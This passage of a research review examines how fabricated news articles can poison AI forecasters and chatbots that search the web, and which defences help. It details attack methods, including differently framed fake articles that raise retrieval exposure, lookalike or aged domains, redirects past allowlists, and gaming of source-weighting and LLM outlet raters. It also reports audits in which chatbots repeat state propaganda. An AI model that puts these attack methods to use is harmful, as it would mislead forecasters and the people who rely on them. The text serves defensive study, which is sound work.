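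In one example, the question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five false passages named Montgomery County and four genuine ones correctly named Lehigh County. All nine were about the same town, so they formed one cluster, and the defence dropped them all, leaving only an apartment listing. The model still answered correctly, probably from memory.

News would trigger this error constantly, because an important, true event produces many relevant articles that are close in meaning, and the suspicion score rises with relevance, number and similarity. Suppose a search returns six reprints of an agency report on a rate decision, two articles by other reporters and two background pieces. Collapsing the copies leaves five texts and loses nothing except any lines that a local editor added. Treating the reprints as suspicious removes the agency report altogether and might also remove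 the other two reporters' articles.

Clustering can also select varied evidence. Bakagianni, Pavlopoulos and Likas (2025), in *TopClustRAG at SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge*, group similar passages and pass representatives of each group to the model. Their system came second for faithfulness to its sources and seventh for correctness in a public contest. The contest didn't involve planted texts, and in an attack this method would also pass the model representatives of a fabricated cluster. But it would keep wire reports, and a cluster of ten fabrications would no longer crowd out everything else.

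### Eight copies or four angles

Extra articles may help an attacker by raising the chance that a search finds the story at all and by filling more of what the model reads. Zhang and Stadie measured the first effect, using stock questions and a forecaster that searches once and reads five passages. They added fabricated articles to the archive and recorded exposure, the share of runs in which at least one of those articles reached the model.

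In one test, on 75 questions, the researchers published an article with up to seven paraphrases of it. In another, on 44 questions, they compared four articles of the same type with four that reported the invented event from different angles: the company's earnings, a competitor in the same sector, the share price and the wider economy.

| Articles in the archive | Exposure | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
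| 75 questions: one | 21% | 28% |
| 75 questions: eight, the original and paraphrases | 28% | 29% |
| 44 questions: one | 25% | 26% |
| 44 questions: four, same framing | 25% | 25% |
| 44 questions: four, different framings | 59% | 42% |

The rise from 21% to 28% is within the margin of error, and two articles did as well as eight. Paraphrases compete for places in the same search results, so if the original ranks too low, its copies probably do too, whereas articles with different framings match different searches. Shared keywords don't explain the gain from reframing, because the reframed articles had no more words in common with the question than the original did. The increase in reversals is less certain than the increase in exposure. The sample of 44 questions is too small to establish it, and about 20% of opposing forecasts reversed even when no fabricated article reached the model.

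Lu and Zhang seem to have found the opposite, that the number of articles matters. In their tests, the reversal rate rose from 56% with one fabricated article to 89% with ten. Much of the difference comes from retrieval. Their forecaster ran six searches per question and usually found the fabricated articles, so adding more mostly increased their share of what it read. When fabrications made up at least three-quarters of the articles it kept, the average shift reached 0.39.

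Their articles were also more varied than paraphrases. The writing model used eight editorial angles, including a breaking report, an exclusive, a regional reaction and a round-up of experts. In that respect, the articles are closer to Zhang and Stadie's framings than to Zhang and Stadie's copies.

The effect of duplicates may also depend on the model. Zhang and Stadie also placed fabricated articles among the five passages on 83 questions where the forecast had confidently opposed the attacker. One article reversed 76% of these forecasts, the same share as three, so a single report was enough for the stronger models. Collapsing ten copies into one would therefore help a small model that is swayed by the number of articles, but would do little for a model that can be swayed by one.

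Copies matter more under partitioned retrieval because they can land in several parts of the archive, and each part is used for a separate forecast. Four differently framed articles raised the reversal rate under this defence from 15% to 38%. On stock questions from ForecastBench, four plain paraphrases raised it from 14% to 34%. A deployer could group copies before splitting the archive and put each group into a single part. This would probably stop the paraphrases, but only if the copies were matched by meaning instead of by shingles.

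### Grouping articles by what they claim

A test for copies can miss articles that frame the same false story differently, because they share very little text. Suppose an attacker invents a recall of 400,000 cars and writes four articles about it, covering the cost to the carmaker, a supplier's cancelled orders, the fall in the share price and the effect on national exports. The articles share a few names and a number, but hardly any five-word runs. Their embeddings may be no closer together than those of any four articles about the car industry. A threshold loose enough to group them would also group genuine articles on unrelated events at the same company.

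A program would instead have to compare claims, extracting from each article who did what, when and on what scale. It would also have to recognize that "the recall", "a $900 million safety charge" and "the halt at the Ohio plant" all refer to one event. Matching too loosely would merge two real recalls into one, while matching too strictly would let an attacker split the group of articles by changing the date or the number of cars.

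Grouping articles by claim cannot separate coordination from honest corroboration, because four reporters who independently confirmed a real recall would produce the same group as the attacker's four articles. The program therefore has to find out where each article got its information, such as a regulator's notice, an agency report, a named official or the reporter's own observation. An attacker can invent a different official for every article, so an origin should count only if the forecaster can check it, for instance by finding the regulator's notice on the regulator's site or the agency report on the agency's. Articles whose origin the program cannot establish would count together as one source.

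This would often require documents that the first search did not return. An agent that can search again could look for the notice itself.

The forecaster also needs a rule for events with only one origin. Zhang and Stadie suggest discounting them, which would act on the doubts that the supervisor in their AIA re-implementation sometimes recorded. They also suggest requiring several independent sources, counting near-duplicates as one, so an attacker would have to supply that many. A strict minimum of two origins would discard a national inflation figure, because every article about it relies on the statistics office. The rule would need an exception for institutions that announce their own decisions and data. It would still reject exclusive reports and local court stories, though many are true and some are the only evidence on a question.

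Zhang and Stadie note that nobody has measured how much genuine news a rule would discard if it removed claims with too few origins. Researchers could test this with resolved questions and an archive that contains no fabricated articles. They would trace each relevant article to its origin, apply the rule, and report how many questions lost all their evidence. The result would depend heavily on the choice of questions, since those with little coverage would lose the most.

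## Studies of source lists, outlet ratings and publication history

To count the independent origins of a story, a forecaster has to know which outlet published each article and whether that outlet can be trusted. The web address can identify the outlet. Judgments about trust usually come from organisations that rate news outlets, though language models can now rate them too. An outlet's history provides some further evidence.

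### Checking where an article appeared

The safest way to check whether a page belongs to an outlet on an allowlist is to compare the list with the registrable domain of the page the program actually fetched. The registrable domain is the part of a web address that somebody can buy. In news.example.co.uk it is example.co.uk, because anyone can register a name under co.uk. Looser tests are easy to fool. If the list contains example.com, a program that looks for that text anywhere in the address would also accept example.com.attacker.net, and one that checks only how the domain name ends would accept fakeexample.com.

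Links can forward a reader to another site, so the program has to check the final address. Some sites forward visitors to any address that the link contains, so an attacker can use a link that starts with a listed domain but leads to the attacker's page.

Most lists also cover subdomains, which makes sense when a newspaper runs business.example.com itself. But if a hosting platform gives each customer a subdomain, listing the platform's domain admits every customer's site. A newspaper may also keep reader blogs or sponsored articles on its own domain, and checking the domain doesn't separate these from the news pages.

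Syndication causes the opposite error. If the search returns an agency report only as a copy on an unlisted site, the allowlist drops it. The program could look for the report on the agency's site and use that version. It shouldn't accept the copy just because the page credits the agency, since the site's operator writes the credit. The publisher field in a data feed has the same weakness, and false labels in that field got past the allowlist that Lu and Zhang tested. The field is trustworthy only if the feed's operator fills it in after checking the address.

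Commercial search tools can do some of this filtering. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, a deployer can give the tool up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, and each entry covers its subdomains. Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts either an allowed list or a blocked list but rejects requests that contain both. An entry can include a path, such as example.com/blog, so a deployer could admit a newspaper's news pages and leave out its sponsored section if the two have different paths. Posit, whose chatlas library connects programs to several models, lists allowed domains as an option for OpenAI and Anthropic but only blocked domains for Google. That list may be out of date, because it omits the blocked-domain option that OpenAI now documents.

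A limit of 100 domains is tight for a forecaster that takes questions on any subject. Lu and Zhang's allowlist had 2,000 publishers, so covering it through OpenAI's tool would take 20 searches for every query. In Zhang and Stadie's re-implementation of AIA, the agents and the supervisor could make up to 63 searches on a question, which would become 1,260. Using a short list for each question would take fewer searches, but the system would need a way to choose the list, and the right local outlets for an obscure question may be hard to name in advance.

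With both tools, the model reads the search results before the deployer sees them, so the deployer can't remove an article first. OpenAI returns the full list of addresses that the model consulted, so a deployer can discard a forecast that used an unwanted site and run it again. This check may be worth the trouble, because one developer reported in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is a single report about blocked domains, and allowed lists may work better.

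Anthropic's tool gives the deployer each result's address, title and date of last update, but encrypts the text. Citations show at most 150 characters of it. To run a machine-text detector or look for near-duplicates, a deployer would have to fetch every page separately. With such a tool, domain lists are the main way to filter pages before the model reads them.

Domain names can also be imitated with lookalike letters. *Anthropic server tools*, a set of unofficial notes, gives the example of a fake amazon.com with a Cyrillic letter in place of the first "a". A program that compares addresses exactly will reject the fake, so the main danger is that a person pastes it into the allowlist by mistake.

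### How organisations rate outlets

NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, has experts assess each site on criteria such as transparency, accountability and the correction of errors, and gives it a score from 0 to 100. *The Role of Search Engines* (2025) reports that a site with a score of 100 meets every criterion and that NewsGuard considers sites below 60 untrustworthy. The data also include each site's political orientation and a list of topics on which it has published disinformation. That list could be more useful to a forecaster than the overall score, because an outlet may be reliable on sport but unreliable on vaccines.

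Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) places outlets on a scale from left to right and separately grades their factual reporting. *News consumption and social media regulations policy*, a 2021 paper, describes how MBFC's bias score worked at the time. Raters gave an outlet between 0 and 10 points each for biased wording, sourcing, choice of stories and political affiliation, and the score was the average. MBFC also gives an overall credibility grade of low, medium or high, which depends on traffic and longevity as well as accuracy and bias, so an honest new outlet starts at a disadvantage.

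Other raters, such as Ad Fontes Media, score individual articles for bias and reliability. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) used Ad Fontes ratings partly for this reason. But human raters can't keep up with breaking news, and a fabricated article may only need to go undetected for a few days.

The raters mostly agree on which outlets are better. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found that the sets generally correlated highly. The researchers then combined them into one score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 domains. No set covers every domain, so they first estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that best captures what the sets have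 in common. Many later studies use these scores, but the score for an obscure domain may be based partly on estimated ratings.

Raters whose scores correlate highly put outlets in a similar order, but they can still disagree about where to set the cut-off. NewsGuard's own cut-off is 60, while *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) counted only sites with 30 or less as low-credibility. An outlet with a score of 45 is therefore untrustworthy by NewsGuard's standard but would not count as low-credibility in the Bluesky study. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), about 58% of the news domains scored above 0.6 on the scale from Lin and colleagues, so a forecaster's allowlist with that cut-off would have dropped about 42% of them.

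### How much of the news has a rating

According to its *News Reliability Ratings* page, NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources, including podcasts and television, and these account for over 95% of online engagement with news. MBFC covers more than 10,000 media outlets, journalists, politicians and countries. The largest combined list seems to be Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which covers 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries.

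Coverage looks much lower when researchers start from links that people post. On the social network Bluesky, NewsGuard's ratings covered 16% of posts with links and MBFC's political ratings covered 13.6%. *Request a Note* (2025) examined the links in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts, and could assign both a quality score and a bias score to 20.6% of notes. Many of those links presumably led to videos, shops or official documents, so these figures don't contradict NewsGuard's 95%.

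For a forecaster, the useful measure of a rater's coverage would be the share of articles relevant to each question that come from rated sources, not the share of engagement. Readers spend most of their time with large publishers, so a rater can cover nearly all engagement while missing thousands of small outlets. A question about a provincial mining permit depends on those small outlets.

Combined lists can also include sources for reasons that may not suit a forecaster. Science Feedback added 892 university domains from a ranking of the world's leading universities and gave them all the maximum score. This is reasonable for a list meant to help scientists and fact-checkers, but if a forecaster used it as an allowlist that accepted subdomains, a student's personal page could pass as a top-rated source.

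### Objections to the ratings

Some critics think that outlet ratings penalise conservative media. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* found a correlation of −0.35 between domains' quality scores and the political leaning of their audiences. Domains with more right-leaning audiences tended to score lower. Leaning therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores (0.35²). The correlation alone can't show whether the raters are unfair or the outlets differ in accuracy.

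Raters can reply that they judge an outlet's conduct, such as whether it corrects errors, and record its political orientation separately. Agreement among six sets of ratings also makes it less likely that the result comes from one rater's prejudice, though all six could share a bias. A forecaster can test whether filtering makes predictions worse on questions where right-leaning outlets do most of the reporting, and a deployer can compare the false-removal rates for outlets of each orientation.

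The bias towards English is harder to dispute. Ad Fontes mainly covers the United States. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) combine two open lists of unreliable sites in *CRED-1* and acknowledge that most of the domains are in English. Science Feedback pools raters because most of them specialise in certain topics or regions. This helps, but 24,000 domains across 100 countries average at most 240 per country, and the real distribution is surely uneven.

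Exclusion lists and allowlists treat unrated sites in opposite ways. CRED-1 contains almost only sites with known problems, and Loth and colleagues advise users to treat any other site as unknown. A forecaster that uses it as an exclusion list will keep an unrated Bolivian newspaper, but also a domain that an attacker registered yesterday, whereas an allowlist rejects both.

### Language models as raters

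Language models could fill these gaps cheaply if their ratings were good enough. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) started with 7,715 English-language domains that NewsGuard had rated, half reliable and half unreliable. They downloaded each site's home page and kept the 2,302 domains that were still active and had enough text. Three models then classified each of these sites as reliable or unreliable without seeing NewsGuard's criteria.

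GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, all now old models, recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They were worse with reliable sites. GPT-4o mini labelled 33% of these unreliable, so its "unreliable" label has a likelihood ratio of at most about 3 (97 / 33). One reason for these mistakes may be that a home page doesn't show how an outlet handles corrections.

MBFC had also rated 977 of these domains. The models agreed with it on over 90% of outlets with high or low credibility, but differed on medium-credibility outlets. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable, Llama 66% and Gemini about half. The models therefore help least with medium-credibility outlets, which is where a deployer most needs help, because many of the outlets that a forecaster has doubts about will be in this group.

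Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models were substantially more likely to call right-leaning sites unreliable than centrist or left-leaning ones. Because the models were compared with NewsGuard, any slant they show is in addition to any slant in NewsGuard's own ratings.

Loru and colleagues also asked for keywords explaining each verdict. GPT-4o mini and Llama often gave "local news" as a sign of reliability, while words such as "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" went with unreliable sites. An attacker could exploit this by giving a fake site the calm layout and community notices of a small-town paper.

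Models can also rate an outlet from its name alone. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) summarises an audit by Yang and Menczer that tested nine models this way. The ratings correlated at 0.79 between models but only at about 0.50 with those of human experts. A second model is therefore a weak check on the first, because both will often make the same mistake. The larger models tended to refuse to rate little-known outlets, which avoids guessing but leaves the forecaster without a rating for them.

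Eldifrawi and colleagues tried to avoid this dependence on reputation by hiding the outlet's name. They collected 25,141 articles from 300 domains, 100 for each of MBFC's three credibility grades. A language model judged each article's factual accuracy with the help of a Google search and checked for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. A decision tree then used the results to rate each domain.

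They gave recent articles more weight, using the formula

1 / (year of the newest article − year of this article + 1).

An article from the newest year counts fully, one from a year earlier counts half, and one from three years earlier counts a quarter. This weighting raised accuracy on MBFC's five levels of factual reporting from 90% to 95%. An older method that relied more on what models had already learned about outlets reached 85%, and most of its errors were on 30 new domains.

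The weighting helps when somebody buys a respected site and starts filling it with lies, because the old record soon counts for less. But it also makes a bad record easy to repair. A site with 20 false articles from 2023 and 20 true ones from 2026 would get a factual share of 80% (20 / 25). An attacker can raise a site's score this way before publishing the one false article that matters. The method also needs a collection of articles from each outlet, about 84 on average in this test, and a new site may have only three.

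Some researchers use models for narrower tasks. In *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers* (2024), a model agreed with human annotators on whether an article opened with the main facts and whether it attacked a person or group. Agreement was only fair on bias and sensational language. All of these criteria describe the writing, so a careful fabrication would meet them. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) takes its quality labels from the website-level scores of Lin and colleagues, because rating tens of thousands of articles by hand is impractical. It has a similar weakness, because a classifier trained this way learns what articles on reputable sites look like, and an attacker will imitate those articles.

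### Putting ratings into the ranking

Ratings can also lower an article's place in the search results without removing it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested a method that retrieves 15 documents by similarity alone, multiplies each one's similarity by a weight for its type of source, and keeps the five with the highest scores. It barely reduced the number of planted documents, but the share of relevant documents among those five rose from 48% to 72%. The test used ten queries, which is too few to be sure of either result.

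Sources of unknown type had a weight of 0.35, compared with 0.40 for user posts and 0.75 for established news. A newspaper article with a similarity of 0.40 scores 0.30, and an article from an unknown outlet needs a similarity of about 0.86 to match it. An unclassified local paper would rarely match the scores of several articles from established outlets.

The method's optional step of adjusting the weights after each query can keep such outlets at the bottom of the ranking, because it changes a source type's weight only when documents of that type reach the top five. In the test, the weight for government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995, while the weight for unknown sources stayed at 0.35. The test also used the correct answers as feedback, which a real forecaster wouldn't have until much later.

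Another option raises a document's weight if it resembles documents with high weights. It multiplies similarity by weight for each of the three nearest documents and adds a tenth of the total. If an article from an unknown source copies three newspaper reports, each with a weight of 0.75, and has a similarity of 0.9 to each, its weight rises from 0.35 to 0.55 (0.35 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.75), more than a blog's initial 0.50. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that this option had little effect on their documents, but it would also raise the weight of a genuine report in which an attacker had changed one fact.

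Reserving just one or two places for unknown outlets might work better, because the forecaster would still see their reports but they couldn't crowd out other outlets. Nobody seems to have tested this on forecasts.

### Whether models respond to source names

Down-weighting by hand would be unnecessary if forecasting models already took the source into account. Lu and Zhang changed the publisher labels on their fabricated articles and found no sign that models considered the source, but several other experiments have found that the source has large effects.

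| Experiment | What the model saw | What it had to do | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whose Facts Win?* | Two conflicting facts with invented sources | Choose one | Most models preferred institutions to individuals |
| Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?* | Two conflicting reports and each source's past accuracy | Choose one | From none to a complete reversal |
| Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief* | Evidence from a reputable or an anonymous source | Answer and state a confidence | Higher confidence for the reputable source |
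| Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory* | A screenshot of an article under a chosen masthead | Judge whether the source was credible | Very large |
| Lu and Zhang | Summaries of articles with different publisher labels | Forecast an event | None |

*Whose Facts Win?* used fictional people and places so that the 13 models it tested could not already know the answers. The models saw two tables, each attributed to a different source, that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality. Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse these preferences, and an attacker can easily repeat a claim.

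Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested separately whether models can identify the better of two sources and whether they act on that knowledge. In each scenario, one source reported A, the other reported B, and the model saw how often each had been right before. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how many choices changed. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always followed it. The swap shifted choices by 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 6 for GPT-5.4.

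A model that responds to a source's record may ignore other relevant information, such as whether reports come from independent evidence. That made a difference of only 0.7 points to GPT-6 Sol's choices, compared with 70 points for GPT-5.4. A deployer would have to test the particular model before relying on it to use either kind of information. Clear instructions can help. Adding a rule for weighing evidence to a structured record of that evidence increased the effect of source history by 39 and 47 points in two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, but produced no comparable change in a 9-billion-parameter model.

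Liao and Cao showed image-reading models the same articles under eight real mastheads and asked whether each was a credible news source. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the balance between "yes" and "no" ranged from about 99.8% yes for the *New York Times* to 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of the outlets largely matched MBFC's ratings, with a correlation of 0.88, though it overrated the *Daily Mail*. Across seven models, an outlet's name, logo or web domain could outweigh the quality of the evidence in the article, but a named author could not.

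That question was directly about credibility, though, and forecasting questions are not. Kim and colleagues tested something a little closer to ordinary use. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with evidence that contained the right answer, attributed either to an authoritative source or to something like an anonymous post. The models stated higher confidence when the source was authoritative, but their accuracy didn't reliably improve.

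The size of Lu and Zhang's models can't fully explain their result, because Qwen2.5-7B, which they used for their main forecaster, did respond to sources in *Whose Facts Win?*. The most likely explanation is still that the summaries left out the labels.

The tasks also differed. In the experiments with large effects, the models usually had to choose between conflicting claims, and the source was one of the few differences between the claims. Lu and Zhang's forecaster read five fabricated articles that agreed with one another, and the genuine news probably didn't mention the invented event. Even a model that prefers newspapers might accept an uncontested claim from an unknown site, especially after reading it five times.

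An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the forecasting model a verified domain beside each summary and changing only the domain. Half of the questions would include a genuine report that contradicts the fabricated one. If the domain affected forecasts only in that half, the earlier result would be due more to the absence of conflicting reports than to the loss of the labels.

Lu and Zhang conclude that sources have to be checked outside the model. This seems right whichever explanation is correct, because a model will either give source names no weight and so screen nothing out, or rely on them and so accept a forged one.

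### Registration dates and first captures

A new outlet has no rating, but public registration records show when its current domain name was first registered. Loth and colleagues found this date for 2,325 of the 2,672 domains in CRED-1 (87%). The median age was 14 years, and the youngest domain was almost a year old. They conclude that domain age is not a strong sign of misinformation, although it works well for detecting phishing sites, which tend to be new. Their score gives age a weight of only 0.05, and a domain gets full marks for age after 20 years.

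The figures are less informative about attacks on forecasters than they appear. Part of CRED-1 comes from a list compiled in 2016, so many of its domains had to be old. Published lists generally contain sites that lasted long enough to be noticed, so a domain that an attacker registers for one question and abandons a week later would probably never appear. CRED-1 also has too few reliable sites (8 of 2,672) for a useful likelihood ratio, which compares reliable and unreliable sites. The data do show that an age limit would let through nearly all established misinformation sites.

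A minimum domain age should stop the cheapest attack, a fabricated article on a new domain, but an attacker can buy an older domain instead. A domain normally keeps its original registration date if the owner sells it or it is auctioned before the registry deletes it. The date resets only if the registry deletes the domain and someone registers it again, so checking registration dates catches only some revived domains. The check also penalises honest outlets that have just opened or changed their name.

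The first capture by an independent crawler or web archive is better evidence of when a site began publishing than its registration date, because a domain can sit unused for years. A capture shows that a page existed by a certain date, and the stored copy shows what was on it. Lu and Zhang relied on crawl times for this reason. A late capture doesn't prove that a site is new, since the crawler may have been slow to find a small site. Search tools don't necessarily supply the date of first capture. Anthropic's results give the date a site was last updated, not when it began.

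The date of an article's first capture is of little use in live forecasting, because genuine and fabricated reports of this morning's news are equally new. The outlet's whole series of captures is more helpful. A two-year gap followed by a new design and a new subject suggests that the domain has changed owners. An honest outlet can also have a gap if it blocks crawlers or a crawler stops visiting it.

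### Topics and authors

A consistent topic is another possible sign that a site's history is honest. If a gardening site suddenly reports on a central bank, a forecaster has reason to doubt it. A program could measure the change of topic by comparing the new article's embedding with those of the site's earlier articles. The check seems easy to beat, because an attacker can have a language model rewrite true financial news for six months and then publish one invented story. General local papers would also score badly, because they cover football, council meetings and, very rarely, a mining dispute that matters to a forecast.

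Author records have a similar problem, because a byline is part of the text and an attacker can copy a real reporter's name. To verify the byline, the forecaster would have to find the article on that reporter's page at the newspaper, which already involves checking the newspaper's domain. A check for an established author would have rejected Zhang and Stadie's fabricated articles, which named no real journalists, but it would stop working once the attacker used a real name. It would also discard agency reports without a byline and articles by new reporters.

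An author record is more useful for independent writers who publish in several places or run their own newsletters, because the writer may have a longer history than the site. The forecaster still needs a link to the new article from a source the writer controls, such as an account that has published under the same name for years.

All these checks work better as reasons to investigate a source further than as reasons to remove it. A forecaster could require a second, independent source for claims from a site with less than a year of archive captures, but accept a single report from a site with ten years of them. An honest new outlet would then lose influence only when no other source confirmed its story, though that would still be a real loss on questions that only the new outlet covers.

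### Signed articles

A digital signature can show where a text came from even after other sites have copied it. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a short code from the article, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. If somebody changes even one figure, the check fails. Signatures would therefore expose Zhang and Stadie's altered articles if the attacker presented them as the publisher's originals.

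A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. A press-release wire, for example, could validly sign a customer's false announcement. The forecaster also has to know whose key it is.

The forecaster also has to check the signature before its own software changes the text. Zhang and Stadie's archives split articles into passages of 220 words, and Lu and Zhang's system summarized articles. Neither a passage nor a summary would match a signature on the full article. An agency report shortened by a local editor would not match its signature either, so legitimate copies would often fail the check.

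A coalition including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC developed Content Credentials, the best-known system of this kind. It attaches a signed record of a file's origin and later edits, and so far it is used mainly for images and video. For written news, a signed feed direct from an agency or a statistics office is probably more practical, because the forecaster needs only a few keys to check the signatures. The forecaster could accept a signed inflation figure from the statistics office at once and apply its other checks to everything unsigned. Requiring a signature on every article would exclude most small outlets, however good their reporting is.

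## Audits of deployed chatbots and the cost of source lists on thinly covered questions

The researchers who fed fabricated articles to forecasters kept those articles off the live web. Other groups have asked commercial chatbots about false stories that were already online. These chatbots search the same open web as many forecasters, so the audits give some idea of what deployed systems do with unreliable sources. The audits don't measure forecasts, however, because a chatbot gives an answer instead of a probability.

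Reported failure rates range from about 5% to 71%, mostly because the auditors chose different questions and counted different things as failures.

### What counts as repeating a falsehood

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rates of chatbots repeating contested or false claims. Its publisher, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), is a non-profit that assesses news sites for disinformation. GDI built its questions from data voids, choosing claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover or ignore. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%.

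GDI counted very different answers as repeating a claim. Asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine, Mistral answered that it had, which according to GDI was false. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reporting it, with no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors. A forecaster could use Claude's answer, since it traces the claim to a single source with a stake in it. If GDI had counted only the answers that presented a claim as true, the rates would have been about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

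GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, and the answers ranged from "no evidence" to an unqualified statement that Russia held the village. If GDI repeated every question that often, its 128 answers cover only 16 claims.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, counted citations instead. Its *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) put about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in late 2025, each ending with the instruction "Cite your sources." In 57% of the responses, the chatbot cited at least one outlet that FDD regards as state-aligned, a category that includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as the Pravda network. An accurate answer that cites Anadolu on a ceasefire therefore counts the same as one that cites the Pravda network for an invented story.

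Demos, a British think tank, tested five models in English, German and French on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of responses endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. The second group includes answers that may have repeated nothing false, so combining it with the first to get a failure rate of nearly half could overstate the problem.

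NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment by the American broadcaster and NewsGuard, used the strictest scoring rule. A response passed only if it opened with a correct answer or challenged the question's false premise, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Six chatbots with web access passed about three-quarters of the time on 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran.

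NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, this time counting an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, which suggests that a model can add some judgment to its search results. The AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links below them.

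### Topics, wording and models

NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on ten false claims circulating in the news. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated them just over 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Its earlier *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the rate at 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. The claims presumably change with the news, so part of any rise or fall may come from harder or easier claims.

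*How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) collected 504 responses from the free versions of four chatbots. The study worded each of seven false narratives in three ways and asked in Armenian, Russian and English. Questions with a false premise drew propaganda less often than neutral questions did (4.2% of answers against 7.2%), perhaps because an obviously false premise makes a model more cautious. When the prompt told the chatbot to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and write an article, the rate was 53.3%.

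A forecaster's search queries are mostly neutral, so the 7.2% is the most relevant of the three figures. But 11 of the 12 wrong answers to neutral questions were about one story, the claim that foreign celebrities had criticised Armenia's prime minister.

OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model that was only ever available to developers, and Mistral objected that Demos had tested a raw model without the safeguards of its finished product. These objections are fair for someone who uses ChatGPT, but they matter less for forecasting because the people who build forecasters usually work with the developer versions.

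| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Any repetition, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| FDD | Three conflicts | A citation of a state-aligned outlet | 57% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Repetition of the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR | 15 false stories from three states | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
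| Demos, as Nilsson-Julien reports it | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Hovhannisyan and colleagues | Seven narratives, neutral wording | Propaganda in the answer | 7.2% |

None of these rates estimates how often an ordinary user sees propaganda, though some people use them that way. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* multiplies an audit rate of roughly 18% by the estimated number of Ukraine-related chatbot responses in the European Union to get about 500,000 Russian-influenced responses a month. Auditors wrote the questions behind the 18% figure for the audit, and nobody knows how closely those questions resemble what people ask.

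Some of the auditors also have something to sell or promote. NewsGuard licenses its ratings and data to AI companies. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes a test in which leading chatbots repeated false narratives 20% of the time and a model with NewsGuard's own safeguards never did. GDI compiles exclusion lists and proposes one as a partial remedy. FDD had its regional experts classify every source by hand and now urges AI companies to keep similar lists. Each organisation therefore had a reason to choose questions on which unprotected chatbots do badly, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

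### Deliberate flooding or missing coverage

The auditors disagree about why chatbots cite these sites. Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that hostile states flood the web so that language models will pick up their stories. Hovhannisyan and colleagues cite good evidence of this intent in leaked documents, where a Russian contractor plans tens of thousands of cloned websites, partly to influence chatbots' answers.

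Miller (2026), who led the Demos audit, reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models' 3,000 responses cited the Russian foundation's material through 437 different links, to a set of sites that made one source look like many. He also reports that 98% of the foundation's audited pages let AI crawlers extract text without limit. The 98% figure needs a comparison, because many ordinary websites don't restrict crawlers either.

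The other explanation is that chatbots cite bad sites when they can find nothing better. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) submitted 13 prompts from two countries to four chatbots, repeating them to collect 416 responses. Only 5% of the responses supported a false claim, and 8% (34 responses) cited the Pravda network. Almost all of these citations came from prompts about details that hardly anyone else had covered, and only four supported the false claim. Prompts about broad claims that major outlets had already debunked produced almost none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if flooding worked in general, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

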